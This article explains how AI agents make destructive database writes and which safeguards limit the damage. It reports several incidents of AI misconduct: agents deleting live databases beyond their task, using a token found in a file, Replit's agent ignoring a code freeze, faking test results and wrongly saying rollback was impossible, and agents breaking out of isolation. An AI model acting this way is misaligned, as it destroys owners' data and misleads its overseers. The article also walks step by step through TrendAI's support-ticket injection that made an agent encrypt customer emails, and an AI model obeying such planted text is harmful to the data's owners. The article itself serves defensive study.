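# Destructive database writes by AI agents, and the safeguards that limit the damage

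## Agents that can write to a database, and how a write destroys data

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a database connection, and reading what they return. Companies connect agents to their databases to sort support tickets, process invoices and answer staff questions about customers. Some of this work requires permission to change records, which also makes it possible for the agent to ruin them. A destructive write is a change that makes existing records unusable by deleting, overwriting or encrypting them. An agent may make one by mistake or because somebody hid an instruction in text it read. In both cases, it uses access the company gave it on purpose. Most of the safeguards come from ordinary database administration and computer security: narrow permissions, approval of large changes, ways to reverse a change, and backups.

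### What a database does with a write

A hypothetical company has a support database. One table has a row for each of its 50,000 customers, and another has a row for each support ticket. Each column holds one kind of fact, such as an email address or a ticket's priority. About 400 tickets arrive each day, and an agent reads each one and sets its priority to low, normal or urgent. Once a week, the support team revises its rules on urgency, and the agent applies the new rules to the past seven days' tickets, about 2,800 rows, in one run. This is the company's only legitimate bulk write. A bulk write is a statement or run that changes more records than the agent's ordinary task requires.

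Programs send commands to most business databases in a language called SQL. An SQL update statement specifies a table, a column, a new value and a condition that selects the rows to change. To mark one ticket as urgent, the agent specifies the tickets table, the priority column, the value "urgent" and the ticket's number. Most of the danger lies in the condition. If it is too broad, the statement also changes rows the agent didn't mean to change. If the agent leaves it out, the statement changes every row in the table without an error, because an update with no condition is valid SQL.

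Databases group statements into transactions, which take effect as a whole or not at all. While a transaction is open, a rollback cancels its changes and leaves the data as it was. A commit makes the changes permanent, and the company must then recover the old values from a backup or from the log of changes that many databases keep. Many database connections commit each statement automatically as soon as it succeeds, unless the program has explicitly opened a transaction. If an agent uses such a connection without opening a transaction, nobody has time to notice a mistake and roll it back.

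Every connection also logs in under a database account, and an administrator decides whether that account may read, add, update or delete rows in each table. The database checks each statement against these rights, but it cannot check whether the company wanted the change. The triage agent needs to read tickets and update only the priority column. It could also do this job with an account that can update every table, but then one bad statement could change the records of all 50,000 customers.

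### How an agent reaches the database

A language model produces only text, so an ordinary program runs tools for it. The program gives the model a list of available tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. An agent sends statements to a database through a database tool, often a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Some database tools offer one narrow operation, such as setting the priority of one ticket. Others accept any SQL that the model writes.

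The triage agent makes two calls for each ticket. The first fetches the ticket, including the customer's words, and the second sets the priority. By the second call, the customer's words are in the same stream of text as the company's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats it as a fundamental vulnerability that the model processes trusted and untrusted text together, with no separation at the source.

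### Why a model cannot dependably tell data from instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in material that an agent reads, to get the agent to treat the text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password or a software flaw. At the invented company, anyone who can file a ticket can attempt it.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a "parameterised query", which sends the statement and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the resemblance misleads security staff. A language model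 only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as a command and another as material to work on. Developers can train a model to prefer the real instructions, label the outside text, or scan it for suspicious content, but he argues that these methods all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not have.

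Labels are the most common of these measures. Developers mark each passage as coming from the company, the user or a tool, and train the model to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that this depends more on how a passage sounds than on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where confusion about the speaker was lowest and 70% where it was highest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes on general grounds that labels and warnings are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, and the role-confusion finding gives a mechanism for that conclusion.

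*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without an enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, a defence could still fail rarely enough for some uses, so measured failure rates matter too.

Those rates have fallen. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The following year, Anthropic reported no successful attack on its Claude Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against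 the earlier Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in content that an agent processed, as they would be in a ticket queue, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

An outsider can file more than one ticket, so even a success rate of a few percent is a risk. If each hostile ticket had an independent 3.77% chance of working, the chance that at least one of fifty (an eighth of one day's intake) would work would be 1 − (1 − 0.0377)^50, or about 85%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist its near copies, and none of these tests used an agent with write access to a customer database. The 85% figure could also be too low, because Ye and colleagues cite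 earlier work in which human testers routinely broke models that had near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks.

Jobs like triage pose a further difficulty because the customer's words are supposed to affect what the agent writes. A ticket that reports an outage should become urgent, and no separation of instructions from data would stop a customer from exaggerating. The company needs each ticket to affect only its own priority, and the database can enforce that limit without relying on the model's judgement.

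David C similarly calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. To estimate the possible damage, he asks what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the triage agent's account can update the customers table, the company should assume that anyone who can file a ticket can update it too. He adds that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

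### Deletion, overwriting and encryption

Once a destructive write has committed, its kind determines what the company sees and who could undo the loss.

| Kind of write | What the table holds afterwards | Does the number of rows change? | Who could supply the old values if there is no backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Fewer rows, or no table | Yes | Anyone who copied them first |
| Overwriting | The same rows with wrong values | No | Anyone who copied them first |
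| Encryption | The same rows with unreadable values | No | Whoever holds the key, or anyone who copied them first |

Deletion is the easiest kind of data loss to notice. If the agent instead replaced all 50,000 email addresses with one address, a check that counts rows would still pass, and the company might not discover the loss until its messages went to the wrong address. Wrong values can also be plausible. If a run set every ticket to "normal", the table would still look healthy.

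Encryption is technically a form of overwriting. The database computes each new value from the old one and a secret key, and the same key (or its partner, in some schemes) recovers the old value. All three kinds of destructive write take the data from its owner, but encryption lets the key holder demand a ransom for returning it. The attacker doesn't need to bring in any software, since databases commonly include encryption functions for legitimate use. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, by Park at the security company Trend Micro, describes a laboratory demonstration in which an agent, while reading a support ticket, replaced every email address in a customer table with text that only the attacker could decrypt.

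An administrator might respond by withdrawing the agent's access to those functions. This takes little effort and is worth doing where the agent doesn't need them, but the same harm can be done without them. ITPro's *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* reports that a criminal copied more than 120,000 records out of a financial registry and then deleted the live database. He used AI tools in his campaign, though ITPro does not attribute the deletion to one. Holding a private copy lets an attacker demand a ransom, just as holding the decryption key would. An attacker who only wants to do damage needs neither, and an agent that destroys data by mistake isn't seeking a ransom. If nobody keeps the key, encrypting data has the same effect as deleting it. The useful questions for the owner are therefore how many rows a write can change and whether the old values survive somewhere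 it can't reach.

### Three causes of a destructive write

Injected text can mislead an agent that the company itself runs. Park calls the pattern "return-to-tool", because the agent reads hostile text and then returns to calling its own approved tools. He explains that the usual defences miss it because a firewall inspecting the ticket on arrival finds ordinary prose, the stored text does nothing until an agent reads it, and the audit log then shows the agent doing permitted things under its own account. PostgreSQL, the database in his demonstration, lets an administrator limit an account to particular columns and rows, so database roles can help more than Park suggests when he argues that they govern only which tables an agent may touch. Attempts of this kind already exist outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting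 AI Agents* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found hidden instructions on live web pages, one of them aimed at making coding agents delete files. The article names no victim, so it is evidence of intent more than of damage.

An agent can also err without an attacker. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes "process corruption", in which an agent makes unintended changes to a system's records. In its example, an agent updating user accounts moves some of them into a status that the company's rules forbid, even after being told not to. Each such update is valid SQL from an authorised account. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* recounts a far larger error, in which a coding agent working on a routine task in a test environment deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car rental software firm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases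 in which agents caused harm without an attacker, though Cyera is a security vendor that sells products to address this problem.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also discusses agents that work around their own confinement. OpenAI's agents did this during internal evaluations, when they broke out of isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although this isn't a mistake by the agent, a database owner can group it with error because neither requires an outsider to send the agent anything.

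The remaining cause is an attacker's own agent, which enters with stolen access. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, reported what his firm, Sysdig, considers the first ransomware operation run by a language model. According to SC Media, the agent logged in with root credentials, which carry every right the database can grant, and encrypted 1,342 configuration items with the database's own encryption function. The investigators could not establish where the credentials came from. The operation still needed a human, however, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* describes a similar division of labour in another ransomware operation, where AI agents did much of the technical work while people kept control of targets and sensitive actions.

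*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the security requirements are the same whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective. This holds well for agents the company runs, but less well for an intruder's agent. Training a model to resist injection does not prevent honest mistakes. Requiring a person to approve bulk writes catches both misled and mistaken agents, but an intruder who connects directly to the database bypasses that rule unless the database itself enforces it. Narrow rights on the triage agent's account limit anyone who uses that account, including someone who stole its credentials, but they do not stop someone with root access. Backups help in every case, provided that the credentials used to destroy the data cannot also reach the backups. The PocketOS agent deleted the database and its volume-level backups in a single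 call, according to the founder, and the Rhysida affiliate targeted victims' backups before encrypting anything.

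## How a support ticket led an agent to encrypt a customer table

Park's team at Trend Micro publishes as TrendAI. Its *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, published in July 2026, describes in full the laboratory demonstration in which a support ticket led an agent to encrypt a column of customer email addresses. *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, published in August, describes the safeguards that the researchers think would have prevented the encryption.

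### What the agent did

The researchers built a small support system with a public ticket form, a PostgreSQL database and an agent whose job was to read new tickets and set their priority. The agent ran in OpenCode, an open-source program for running coding agents, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o in the run that TrendAI shows. It sent SQL to the database through an MCP server. A scheduled task started the agent regularly, and no person reviewed its actions.

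The agent's database account could read and write, which TrendAI describes as the legitimate access any agent needs to update records. But the account's rights also covered the customers table, and setting a ticket's priority doesn't require changing that table.

The attacker's part consisted of filing one ticket through the public form, with instructions in the description field. When the schedule next started the agent, events ran in this order:

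1. The agent fetched the ticket and treated the instructions in it as part of its work.
2. It switched on pgcrypto, an extension that comes with PostgreSQL and adds encryption functions to the database.
3. It replaced the email address in every row of the customers table with ciphertext, the unreadable output of encryption. The passphrase was one that the attacker had chosen.
4. It set the ticket's priority, as it would have done for any other ticket.

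The agent's closing message mentioned only the last step. The company's standing instructions had told the agent not to explain its database operations, so the omission didn't look odd. An employee who opened the ticket afterwards would have found it triaged.

### What stopped working

The attack left the names, tickets and other columns intact, but changing the email column disrupted much of the service because the system used email addresses to identify customers. When a customer logs in by email, the application looks for the typed address in the customers table, and after the attack it found no match. Password resets also failed, and outgoing messages such as receipts and notifications bounced. At the hypothetical company with 50,000 customers, the same statement would have locked out everyone who logs in by email.

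The damage began when the write committed and would have lasted until the company either restored the old addresses or found the passphrase. The attacker could remove the most visible copy of the passphrase by editing or deleting the ticket. TrendAI suggests that responders might still find the passphrase in PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, which records changes to the database, but van de Meent (2023) explains in *pg_waldump* that this log does not record the statements themselves.

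### Why the usual defences stayed quiet

TrendAI explains convincingly why neither malware scanners nor containers would have helped. Scanners look for hostile programs, but the encryption ran inside the database server itself. Even if the agent and the database had been isolated in containers, the agent would still have needed to send statements to the database to do its job.

TrendAI is less convincing about access rules. It argues that role-based access control (rights granted through database roles) could not have stopped the attack on its own because the agent was authorised to update the email column. But the agent's job did not require that permission, and TrendAI's own remedies include an agent that writes to the database but may update only the priority column. The access rules in the demonstration permitted the attack because they were too loose.

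The agent's database account also had the unusual right to install the pgcrypto extension. According to PostgreSQL's manual page *pgcrypto*, an account that is not a superuser needs the CREATE privilege on the database to do this. Ordinary permission to read and update rows doesn't include that privilege. Lane (2020), who announced the change that let non-superusers install pgcrypto, notes in *Mark some contrib modules as "trusted"* that the privilege belongs by default to the database's owner. PostgreSQL's manual page *CREATE EXTENSION*, for version 18.3, gives the same rule. If pgcrypto was off before the ticket arrived, as TrendAI's description implies, then the triage agent was using a superuser's account or the owner's, or someone had granted its account the extra privilege. TrendAI states that the attack "did not need privileged access", which is true of the attacker, who needed only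 the form, but not of the agent.

The set-up is still plausible, because a developer who connects an agent in a hurry may well use the account that created the database. But the demonstration applies most directly to companies that have connected an agent in this way, or that had already enabled pgcrypto for another purpose.

A database log would not show which ticket had prompted a statement, so TrendAI recommends a separate log of each tool call, with its input, its output and the text that triggered it. The database activity was still unusual for a triage agent, which had never needed to install an extension or rewrite the customers table, but the test system had no rule to detect it. TrendAI's list of alert rules covers agents that change the database's structure or query tables outside their assigned set. It also suggests canary records, which are fake rows that no legitimate task would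 touch, so that any access to them raises an alert.

An alert would probably have come too late to save the email addresses, because a single statement can rewrite a table before anyone reads a warning. But with an alert, the company could have learned of the damage before customers reported it. TrendAI adds that early detection can keep the encrypted values from spreading into backups.

### What the attack needed

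The attack depended on several conditions, most of which were choices the system's owner could have made differently. Among the safeguards in the table, a write-scoped role is a database account that can change only the tables, columns and rows its task needs. A confirmation requires a reviewer to approve a proposed write before it takes effect.

| What the attack needed | Safeguard that breaks the chain | What could still go wrong |
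|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text reached the agent | None, short of closing the form | Filters miss text that looks ordinary |
| The model followed that text | Firmer instructions, a screening model or a more resistant model, none of which is certain to work | Some attempts get through |
| The agent that read the ticket also held the write rights | A reading agent that can pass only a ticket number and a priority to a separate writing agent | Wrong priorities |
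| The database tool accepted any SQL | A tool or proxy that allows only the priority update | Wrong priorities |
| The account could update customers' email addresses | A write-scoped role limited to the priority column | Wrong priorities |
| The account could switch on pgcrypto | An account without the CREATE privilege | Overwriting or deletion, if the account's other rights allow it |
| The write took effect without approval | A confirmation that shows the statement and the number of rows | A reviewer approves it carelessly |
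| No copy of the old addresses was within the company's reach | A backup that the agent's credentials cannot alter | An outage until the restore, and the loss of recent changes |

The write-scoped role is the simplest measure that would have stopped this attack outright. The database would have refused the update to the customers table no matter what the agent had read or what the model had generated in response. A tool or proxy that allows only one operation gives the same protection before a query reaches the database, provided it enforces the limit. The same TrendAI report describes a connector that was advertised as read-only but still allowed an agent to write.

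Splitting the agent in two also works, with a small gap. In TrendAI's example, the agent that reads the ticket passes on a ticket number and a priority from 1 to 3, and the system rejects anything else, so no instruction about the customers table could get through. A misled reading agent could still give the number of someone else's ticket and lower that ticket's priority. The company can close this gap by having ordinary code fill in the ticket number, so that the model chooses only the priority.

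Withholding the CREATE privilege is worth doing, but its protection is limited. In TrendAI's walk-through of a well-defended system, the attack stops when a proxy blocks the agent from enabling the pgcrypto extension. An account with the same update rights could still overwrite the addresses without pgcrypto.

OpenCode can pause for approval, but the user has to turn this on. Its *Permissions* documentation page states that most permissions default to "allow", so those actions run without approval. A pause is useful only if the program around the model enforces it. If the company only instructs the model to ask before large changes, injected text can override that instruction. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, states that the program enforces the permission rules and that instructions in a prompt cannot change what it allows. TrendAI also reproduced the attack in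 Claude Code, but does not report which permission rules were in force.

TrendAI assessed these safeguards by reasoning and did not report rerunning the attack with any of them in place. A test is less important for the database rights, because PostgreSQL is well understood to refuse forbidden updates, than for confirmation, which depends on whether employees read the statement on the screen even when they are tired.

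### How much the demonstration proves

TrendAI reproduced the encryption in three agent frameworks: OpenCode, Claude Code and a custom agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. It also reports the same result with six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A defect in one product is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

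The report calls the final version of the ticket reliable but doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, so a model could be on the list after one success in two tries or in two hundred. TrendAI also ran a larger experiment of 2,600 trials, but it measured data theft, so it doesn't show how often the encryption attack worked.

The researchers also built the system they attacked, so they knew its table and column names, decided how much access the agent had, and could retry after every failure without alerting anyone. An outsider would have to guess the names and the level of access, though "customers" and "email" are easy guesses, and each failed ticket would leave a trace that staff might notice. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack is possible against a system of this design, but not how many companies run one.

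TrendAI sells security products, so it has a reason to make the threat sound large, and it sometimes claims much more than its evidence supports. Park's first article, for example, is subtitled *Your AI Agent Is Already Compromised*. But readers don't need to trust the company much to accept the mechanism, because each step uses a documented feature of PostgreSQL and a weakness of language models that many other researchers have measured. An administrator can also put several of the recommended safeguards in place by changing configuration, without buying anything.

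No independent group appears to have published a replication of the encryption attack by early October 2026. The closest real event is the JADEPUFFER operation, in which the intruder's own agent broke in through an old flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications (The Next Web, 2026). The operation confirms that attackers will use a database's own encryption against its owner, but it is not a case where someone used a support ticket to manipulate a company's agent.

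### Whether a better model would have refused

TrendAI calls the vulnerability "architectural, not model-level", meaning that it comes from the design of the whole system, in which one agent reads text from outsiders and also has tools that can change important data. It argues that newer models may refuse particular wordings, but this trick or a successor will keep working as long as that design remains.

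Part of this claim can be confirmed without further experiment. If the agent's account could write only to the priority column, the agent could not encrypt any addresses, even with the same model (GPT-4o) and the same hostile ticket. Using a better model with the original broad account would make the attack less likely to succeed, but the company would have to measure by how much.

The prediction about newer models is harder to support from TrendAI's own results, because the six models it tested were already behind the frontier when it published. By late 2025 their developers had released Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and several more generations have followed. Nobody appears to have published results of the encryption test for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, so the best available evidence comes from general tests of prompt injection.

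Attack success rates in those tests vary widely between models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives earlier results from Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%. The Decoder later reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 is rough because the two tests may have differed in their details, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

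In the Opus 4.5 results, repeated attempts also made a successful attack more likely. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded about 38% of the time in ten attempts and about 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates are lower, particularly at a hundred, evidently because some targets keep resisting repeated attempts while others fail early. A company can't easily tell in advance which kind its own agent is.

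Other results support TrendAI's emphasis on the surrounding system. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic released with the model in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. A triage agent with a database connection doesn't closely resemble either setting, so its owner can't assume that the coding environment's zero success rate applies.

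Some developers are trying to rely less on the model to prevent such attacks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that uses information-flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically. With this method, software labels data by its origin and blocks an action if the label on the data influencing it doesn't permit that action. For ticket triage, the rule would have to let a customer's words influence only one database write, the one that sets the priority of that customer's ticket.

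The description "not model-level" is therefore too strong, since a model that ignored the ticket would have left the email addresses alone, and recent models probably ignore far more such tickets than GPT-4o did. TrendAI's advice not to rely on models ignoring them is better supported. An administrator can check an account's permissions and confirm that a forbidden update fails, but can't confirm in the same way that a model will ignore the next malicious ticket, even if it has resisted earlier attacks.

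## Destructive writes that have happened in real systems

The best-documented destructive writes in real systems mostly came from coding agents, which write and run software for a developer. Nobody had attacked these agents. They held or found credentials that worked on live data and deleted that data while trying to do something else. The exception is JADEPUFFER, where the agent belonged to the attacker.

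### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

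The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where the cloud provider, Railway, kept the data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. The deletion took one request and, by Crane's count, nine seconds.

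Crane complains that every Railway token carries full rights. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database* that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. A token limited to staging should have stopped this deletion. Crane also wants limits by operation, so that a token made for web domains could not delete anything.

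PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it said it had broken, and that response made the story famous. The explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since the model composed it afterwards. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so read literally, it didn't cover deleting a Railway volume.

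Reports differ on how much PocketOS recovered. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the company could not fully recover the last few months of data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

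On the Sunday, however, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes, as Leib reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire* (2026). Cooper confirmed this, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". These statements should outweigh the first reports, because Crane had contacted lawyers only a day earlier and had little reason to flatter Railway. PocketOS apparently got everything back, although neither side gave a count of restored rows, and its customers had spent a Saturday without current records. The 30 minutes must be counted from a later conversation with Cooper, because Crane had tagged him on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

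Crane thought the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case a data centre fails. He does not specify which copy the company used.

Railway's website had long delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but its API (the interface that programs call) deleted immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make clearer what each token allows. Railway's staff already knew that API deletions were immediate. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee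 answered that API deletions were immediate and permanent. PocketOS's rescue therefore went beyond what Railway was telling customers to expect.

Railway's help may not extend to other kinds of loss either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on the forum, a customer who had deleted tables with an SQL statement asked for the same help. Railway replied that the two situations were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume through Railway's own systems, which have safeguards for volume deletion. An agent that sends destructive SQL does its damage inside the database, so its owner shouldn't count on the provider to undo it.

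### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit is an online development platform. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted the live database anyway, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized*. The *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, adds that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes and that the agent had produced fake data and fabricated test results.

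Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post that SFist (2025) reproduces that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the database still accepted the agent's writes.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback, and it worked. Lemkin's posts about the deletion and the recovery, reproduced by LatestLY, are both dated 18 July, so the data was probably missing for a day or so at most. In Replit, a "rollback" returns a whole project to an earlier saved version, rather than cancelling an open database transaction. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, this covered database changes, contrary to what the agent had said.

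Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. NDTV also reports a planning mode in which the agent can chat but not act. Separation is the stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the user choosing the right mode or the model following an instruction.

### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026, a coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the platform's servers, database and automatic backups, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Alexey Grigorev, who ran the platform, published an unusually detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

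The deletion went through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources. Terraform uses a state file to keep track of the resources it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create them all again. He noticed and stopped it, then asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied the old state file to the new computer for comparison. The agent unpacked the old file, which listed the production system, and it replaced the new one. The agent then said it would be cleaner to have Terraform remove everything in the state file. Grigorev thought the file listed only duplicates and let the agent go ahead.

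Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which several earlier choices made more damaging. Grigorev had put a new website under the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate. He had also let the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing each plan himself. He blames himself for delegating that work to the agent and for not testing the backups.

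Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the database, found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own console. AWS restored the data 24 hours after the deletion, and he then counted 1,943,200 rows in one table. He had upgraded his support contract to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his bill. He writes that the older courses would have been permanently lost without the hidden backup.

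He made more changes than anyone else in these cases:

- The agent no longer runs Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and runs it himself.
- Deletion protection is on in both Terraform and AWS, so removing the database takes an extra deliberate step.
- Some backups now sit outside Terraform's control, with earlier versions kept.
- An automatic job restores the latest backup every night and runs a query to check that the restored database works.
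- The inventory is in shared storage, so a change of laptop can't leave it behind.

The first two make a repeat less likely, and the backup changes would help even if the agent found another way to delete the database.

### Claude Opus 5 and the test database

On 28 July 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 reportedly deleted all 22 tables of a developer's live database (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1676*, 2026). The developer had given the agent access to production and asked it to repair the database's structure for a personal project. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. Prisma can compare two versions of a structure using a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it may empty at any time. The agent supplied the live database's address as that of the shadow database, and Prisma emptied it.

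The developer complained that the loss came within ten minutes of trying the new agent. He later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. "Rebuilt" probably means that some original records were gone, but the summary doesn't give the share he rebuilt.

This case has the weakest evidence of those described here, because the three reports listed in the database all go back to one anonymous Reddit post. One of them also dates the event to early August instead of July. The mechanism is at least plausible, since the tool normally empties a shadow database. The case also shows how hard it can be for someone approving an agent's commands to spot a dangerous one, because a comparison sounds harmless and the only sign of danger here was an address.

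Two days after the reported date, Madden (2026) announced on Prisma's own blog, in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, that Prisma 8 would have no shadow database and no reset command. The timing doesn't prove that this case prompted the change. Removing the feature is still a better remedy than warning the agent about it, because a wrong address can then no longer trigger it.

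### JADEPUFFER

JADEPUFFER is the only case in which an agent encrypted the records of a real organisation, which Sysdig does not name. The intruder's agent logged in to a MySQL database server with full rights and attacked a table of configuration items, the settings that the victim's other software read in order to run.

Most of what Sysdig can report directly comes from code it captured, which the agent ran from an intermediate machine. According to Clark, the agent used MySQL's encryption function to make an encrypted copy of the settings. It then deleted the original table and the table of earlier versions, and left a ransom note, which it revised two minutes later. Later code deleted entire databases. The figure of 1,342 encrypted items comes from the ransom note, and Clark describes no separate count.

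The code generated a random key, displayed it once, and did not save it or send it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. A trace of the key might survive in the operator's records, since the agent evidently read the results of its commands, but the victim could not have known this.

Sysdig inferred, on good evidence, that a language model ran the attack. The code was full of plain-language comments explaining why each target mattered. The agent once diagnosed a failed login and sent a working fix 31 seconds later, faster than a person could plausibly have read the error and written the fix. It also acted on text planted in the system in a way that required understanding the text.

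Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so it can't tell how much a person had decided in advance. According to a comment in the code, the agent had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin documentation, but it is also a working wallet. The model may have repeated it from its training data, or the operator may control it.

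Clark advises others to keep a database's administrative account off the public internet and to stop the configuration service from logging in as root. Either measure would have narrowed the agent's options, but the victim would still have needed a copy on another system to restore the settings once the original table was gone. The report does not describe what the victim changed afterwards.

### Comparing the cases

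| Case | Access that made the damage possible | Time | What the owner recovered | Main missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token covering the whole cloud account | Nine seconds to delete; about two days to recover | Apparently everything | A token limited to staging |
| Replit | A development agent that could write to production | Recovery reported the same day | The database | Separate development and production databases |
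| DataTalks.Club | Permission to run Terraform on production | One command to delete; 24 hours to recover | The database | A person's review of the deletion plan |
| Claude Opus 5 | Production access for a repair job | Within ten minutes of starting, by the developer's account | Most of the content, some of it rebuilt | A separate test database, with no production credentials |
| JADEPUFFER | Root access to the database server | Not stated for the encryption | Nothing, as far as Sysdig reports | No administrative login from the internet |

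In all four errors, the agent had access to live data while doing a task meant for something disposable. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, Replit's was in development, Grigorev's was cleaning up duplicates, and the Opus 5 agent needed a scratch database. People can also lose track of which data is live, as Grigorev did. The dependable remedy is to keep credentials for disposable systems from working on production, so that the same mistake destroys only a copy.

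The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deleted the disk or server underneath the database, using the cloud account's permissions, and never sent a destructive SQL statement. A database role with limited write access, the simplest fix for the attack TrendAI ran in its laboratory, would therefore not have prevented either loss. Someone who has restricted an agent's database account still has to find out what other credentials the agent can reach, including any left in files on the same machine.

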